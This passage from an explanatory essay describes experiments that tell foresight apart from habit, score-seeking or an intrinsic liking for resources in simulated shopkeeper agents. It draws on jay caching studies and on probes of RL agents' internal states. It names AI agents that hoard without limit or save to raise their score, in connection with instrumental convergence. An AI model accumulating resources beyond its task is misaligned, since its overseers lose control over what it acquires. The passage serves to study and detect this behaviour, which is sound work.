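An agent may also save because its score rewards wealth. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps 300 coins in reserve in the town with no shocks and 500 in a risky one. Only the extra 200 coins are a response to risk. To explain the other 300, the designer can run both towns again with a score that ignores money left at the end. If the 300 coins disappear from the town with no shocks, the shopkeeper was saving them to raise its score. If they remain, habit is a more likely explanation.

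A preference for flour itself is harder to detect. Suppose the agent values each stored sack at 0.6 coins a period, whether or not it ever uses the sack. Each sack then effectively costs 0.4 coins to store instead of 1. The agent holds 30, 40, 46 and 48 sacks at the four hazards above zero, and none at zero. An agent that had no special liking for flour but overestimated every hazard by a factor of 2.5 would hold exactly the same amounts.

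The designer can tell these two agents apart by cutting the carrying cost to half a coin in the town where nothing goes wrong. The agent that overestimates hazards still holds no flour, since 2.5 times a hazard of zero is zero. The agent that likes flour now gains more from each sack than it pays in storage, so it fills the back room.

### Using the reserve and knowing when to stop

An agent that holds flour for emergencies should use it when an emergency occurs. Suppose the bakers need 30 sacks during a one-day shock and the shop has 40. An agent that hands over only 10 gives up 2,000 coins to keep the 20 other sacks they need, which it could soon replace at the normal price. It may value the flour for itself, or it may have learned in training to acquire flour but not to use it.

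Holding back some flour can be sensible if the shock may last for days and the penalties may rise. A test with one-day shocks avoids this problem. An agent may also fail to use its reserve through incompetence. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, for example, agents running online shops left money in a platform wallet while their bank balance was negative. The researcher should therefore check whether the agent looked in the back room and knew how to take flour out.

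It also matters whether the agent keeps adding to its reserve beyond any useful amount. In the flour town, no shock requires more than 50 sacks, so the 51st is never needed. An agent unsure of this limit might still want a few more, but at a hazard of 0.05, the 51st would be worth its carrying cost only if the agent thought at least a fifth of shocks required more than 50. A designer can remove most of this doubt by stating the limit in the bakers' contract.

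The designer can test whether an agent is preparing for shocks or hoarding by making the back room larger. An agent preparing for shocks at a hazard of 0.05 should hold about 40 sacks whether the room has space for 60 or 600, while a hoarder will keep filling the space. The designer could also give the agent 200 free sacks. The best response is to sell about 160 of them at once. An agent that keeps them all may want flour for its own sake, or it may not have realised that it could sell.

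These checks matter for the instrumental convergence thesis, because an agent that stops at a useful amount is much less concerning than one that accumulates without limit. The test needs a score that, unlike the cash score at the software company, doesn't reward accumulation.

### Jays that store food for breakfast

Researchers who study animals have long had to distinguish foresight from habit without being able to ask their subjects what they expect. Under the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals cannot prepare for a need they don't currently have. In *Episodic memory in animals?*, Zentall (2025) connects this hypothesis to whether animals can recall particular events from their past. The best-known test of planning in food-storing birds is a pair of experiments that Raby and colleagues published in 2007.

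*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with California scrub-jays. In the first, the birds spent the first two hours of each morning for six days in one of two compartments. One always provided breakfast and the other never did. On the sixth evening, the birds could store food in both compartments for the first time. They stored more in the compartment where they had gone hungry. In the second experiment, both compartments provided breakfast, but each had a different food. The birds preferred to store each food in the compartment where it had been missing.

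According to Science News' *Bird Plans*, the researchers ground the food to a powder during training so that the birds couldn't store it. The birds had therefore never found food they had stored in the hungry compartment, and could not have learned from that reward. A researcher can test an artificial agent the same way, by letting it experience shortages while it can't store anything, then opening the back room and recording its first decision.

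Science News quoted the psychologist Sara Shettleworth as saying the results "unambiguously" met the criteria for planning. But Amodio and colleagues also credit her with an alternative explanation, which they call *compensatory caching*. Jays may simply tend to store a food wherever they have seen less of it, which would spread their food around and protect it from thieves without any planning for the next day's breakfast.

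They designed a test in which this habit and foresight would lead birds to choose different places. Over nine days, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation. In one experiment, food was available every other day. This was the schedule for birds that started with food:

| Compartment | Visits so far | Next visit, if the pattern continued |
|---|---|---|
| First | Food, none, food | None |
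| Second | None, food, none | Food |
| Third | Food, none, food | None |

A bird with the compensatory habit should store the most food in the second compartment, where it had found food only once. A bird that expected the pattern to continue should use the first compartment, and perhaps the third, because those would be empty on its next visit.

The birds did neither. The best explanation, with a probability of 0.72, was that they had spread their food evenly. Compensatory caching had a probability of 0.16, and both versions of foresight were much less likely. In the other experiment, which alternated two foods, the results mostly reflected each bird's favourite food. Only six birds completed each experiment, and each bird took the test once. Amodio and colleagues say they can rule out very large effects but may have missed smaller ones. The changing schedule may also have been too complicated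 or too unlike anything the birds would encounter in the wild.

Attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed success. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of research on animal memory, reports that scrub-jays stored food where they expected no breakfast but Canada jays did not. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) suggest in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* that the Canada jay experiment may have had too few birds.

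Brea and colleagues also showed how a bird could pass these tests through simple learning. In their computer model, a bird has a separate hunger level for each food and a preference for each storage place. When it is hungry for a food, its preference for storing that food in the places around it slowly increases. If it later finds its stored food gone or spoiled, its preference for that place falls. So a bird that has been hungry in one compartment stores more food there, even though it never predicts what will happen the next morning.

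The researchers compared this simple model with a planning model, which replays remembered events to work out the result of storing food in each place. Over 28 published experiments, the planning model did no better. When the simulations used as many birds as the real experiments, the simple model reproduced the significance of the main results only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, it did so 85 to 90 per cent of the time. However, Brea and colleagues adjusted the model separately for each experiment, and a single set of parameters did not capture the large differences between experiments. Their results show that simple learning is enough to explain the birds' behaviour, but not that the birds' brains work this way.

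The same debate extends to other species. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) argues that animal cognition researchers underrate associative learning. He used a learning model to simulate well-known experiments in which apes and ravens seemed to plan.

A simulated shopkeeper could likewise learn to store flour wherever it had run short. In a town where the same road always fails, this would look exactly like foresight. To distinguish the two, the designer could give the shop two warehouses on different roads. After many shortages at the first warehouse, the designer could send the agent a letter saying that builders have replaced the bridge on the first road and found cracks in the bridge on the second. An agent that relies on past shortages will keep filling the first warehouse, while one that forecasts from the evidence should switch to the second. The designer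 can repeat this test with thousands of agents, which is impossible with jays.

### What researchers can read from a network

An AI agent's neural network turns what the agent observes into a long list of numbers, its *internal state*, and then turns those numbers into an action. To find out whether the state contains a particular fact about the world, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts the fact from those numbers, often using just a weighted sum. If the probe predicts the fact accurately on data it was not trained on, the fact is *decodable*.

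Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used probes on agents in ForageWorld, a simulated wilderness where the agents look for food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The world is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, but an agent sees only the 9 by 11 area around it. Its reward depends on four quantities, each of which should stay above 5, half its maximum:

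$$R = 0.1 \times \left(1 + \sum_i \text{sign}(x_i - 5)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of health, food, drink or energy, and the sign is 1 above 5 and −1 below it. An agent gets 0.5 per step when all four levels are above 5 and 0.3 when one is below. Raising food from 6 to 9 does not increase the immediate reward, but it gives the agent more time before its food falls too low. Agents therefore have a reason to keep a buffer, but they are not rewarded for accumulating as much as possible.

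The agents had a *recurrent* network, which carries information from one step to the next and so serves as a memory. A probe using the 512 numbers in the network's internal state could predict where an agent had been, and where it would be, up to 50 to 100 steps away. It predicted better than a baseline that used the average distance travelled. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of memory and planning in agents that have no explicit model of their world.

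The evidence for planning is weaker than it may sound, because an agent halfway along a familiar route has a predictable future position even if it has planned nothing. A stronger baseline would predict the agent's future position from its current position, direction of travel and the usual routes. The researchers had also given these agents the extra training task of reporting their own position. When they removed this task, the probe did no better than the researchers' baseline, and the agents performed worse in large arenas. The researchers had therefore deliberately encouraged the network to store the information that the probe found.

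The probe predicted positions, not shortages, so it doesn't show that an agent expected its food to run out. The agents' choices are more relevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at which food patch an agent chose to return to, 50 steps before it ate there. Agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows and avoided those where they had met more predators. The agents may have expected the predators to come back, or they may have developed an aversion to those places, similar to the simulated jays' preferences.

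### Information the agent doesn't use

Another study of simulated foraging shows that an agent can have useful information without acting on it. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to find food in a three-dimensional field. Each agent had a satiety level between 0 and 100 that fell steadily, and its reward at every moment was its current satiety. The agent died if its satiety reached zero. Food could raise satiety by up to 50, but never above 100, so an agent that ate when nearly full wasted most of the meal.

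The researchers tested how well an agent's satiety and the time until its next meal predicted its *value function*, the agent's own estimate of how much reward it will get from now on. Satiety was a strong predictor for agents that received a direct signal of it. For agents with neither a signal nor a memory, which had no way to tell how full they were, satiety did not predict the estimates. Recurrent agents without a signal could work out their satiety from memory, and it helped predict their estimates.

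But they did not use this information to avoid waste. Agents with a satiety signal often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full and waited until they could benefit from eating it, in effect keeping the food in the field as a reserve. Recurrent agents without the signal did not wait, and they wasted even more food than the agents without memory.

This is possible because the network uses the same internal state to calculate its value estimate and its actions, but calculates them separately, so information about satiety can affect one and have little effect on the other. The recurrent agents may also have estimated their satiety too roughly to judge when to wait. In either case, a researcher who had examined only their value functions might have expected them to eat more carefully than they did.

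When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed most of the connections in the networks of their ForageWorld agents, the probes predicted position somewhat better, but the agents behaved and performed much as before. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much an agent uses the information.

### Looking for the hazard inside the shopkeeper

To look for an expectation about the bridge, a researcher could run an agent in 1,000 flour towns, half of them safe and half risky, and save its internal state each morning. The researcher would then train a probe on some of the towns and test how well it identifies the risky ones among the rest. The probe's predictions should be no better than the best forecast from the evidence the agent has seen. If they are better over many towns, the agent has probably picked up an unintended clue about which towns are risky.

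A successful probe still doesn't prove that the agent has worked out the risk. Yamin and colleagues point out that training a probe requires labelled examples, which add outside information and make it harder to treat the probe's output as the model's own belief. Here the labels identify the risky towns, so even if the agent's internal state records only the number of late deliveries, the probe can learn to associate late deliveries with risk. The researcher should therefore compare the probe with a similar one given only the delivery record. If both do equally well, the agent may have remembered the deliveries without drawing any conclusion from them.

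A more direct test is to shift the agent's internal state in the direction that the probe associates with a risky town, leave everything else unchanged, and see what the agent orders. If it had been holding 10 sacks and now orders enough to hold 39, the information the probe detects affects its decisions. If nothing changes, the agent may not use that information, or it may use another copy elsewhere in the network. The researcher should also try random shifts of the same size, since disturbing a network can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the bridge.

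If the agent has a value function, the researcher can ask it how much each extra sack is worth. Under the holding rule, the average gain per period from adding a sack to a stock of $s$ is

$$hb\left(1 - \frac{s}{50}\right) - c$$

Suppose the value function, converted to coins per period, gives the first sack a value of 4 coins and the 26th a value of 1.5. The drop of 2.5 coins over 25 sacks implies that $hb$ is 5, which fits a hazard of 0.05 with a penalty of 100 coins. As with the stock, a hazard of 0.10 with a penalty of 50 coins would fit equally well.

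This method can, however, detect a liking for flour without changing the carrying cost. An agent that values flour for its own sake adds the same amount to the value of every sack, so the drop in value from the first sack to the 26th stays at 2.5 coins. If the agent overestimated the hazard by a factor of 2.5, the drop would be 6.25 coins. The estimates are most reliable for amounts of stock the agent has often held, because an agent that has always kept 40 sacks has had little chance to learn what the first one is worth.
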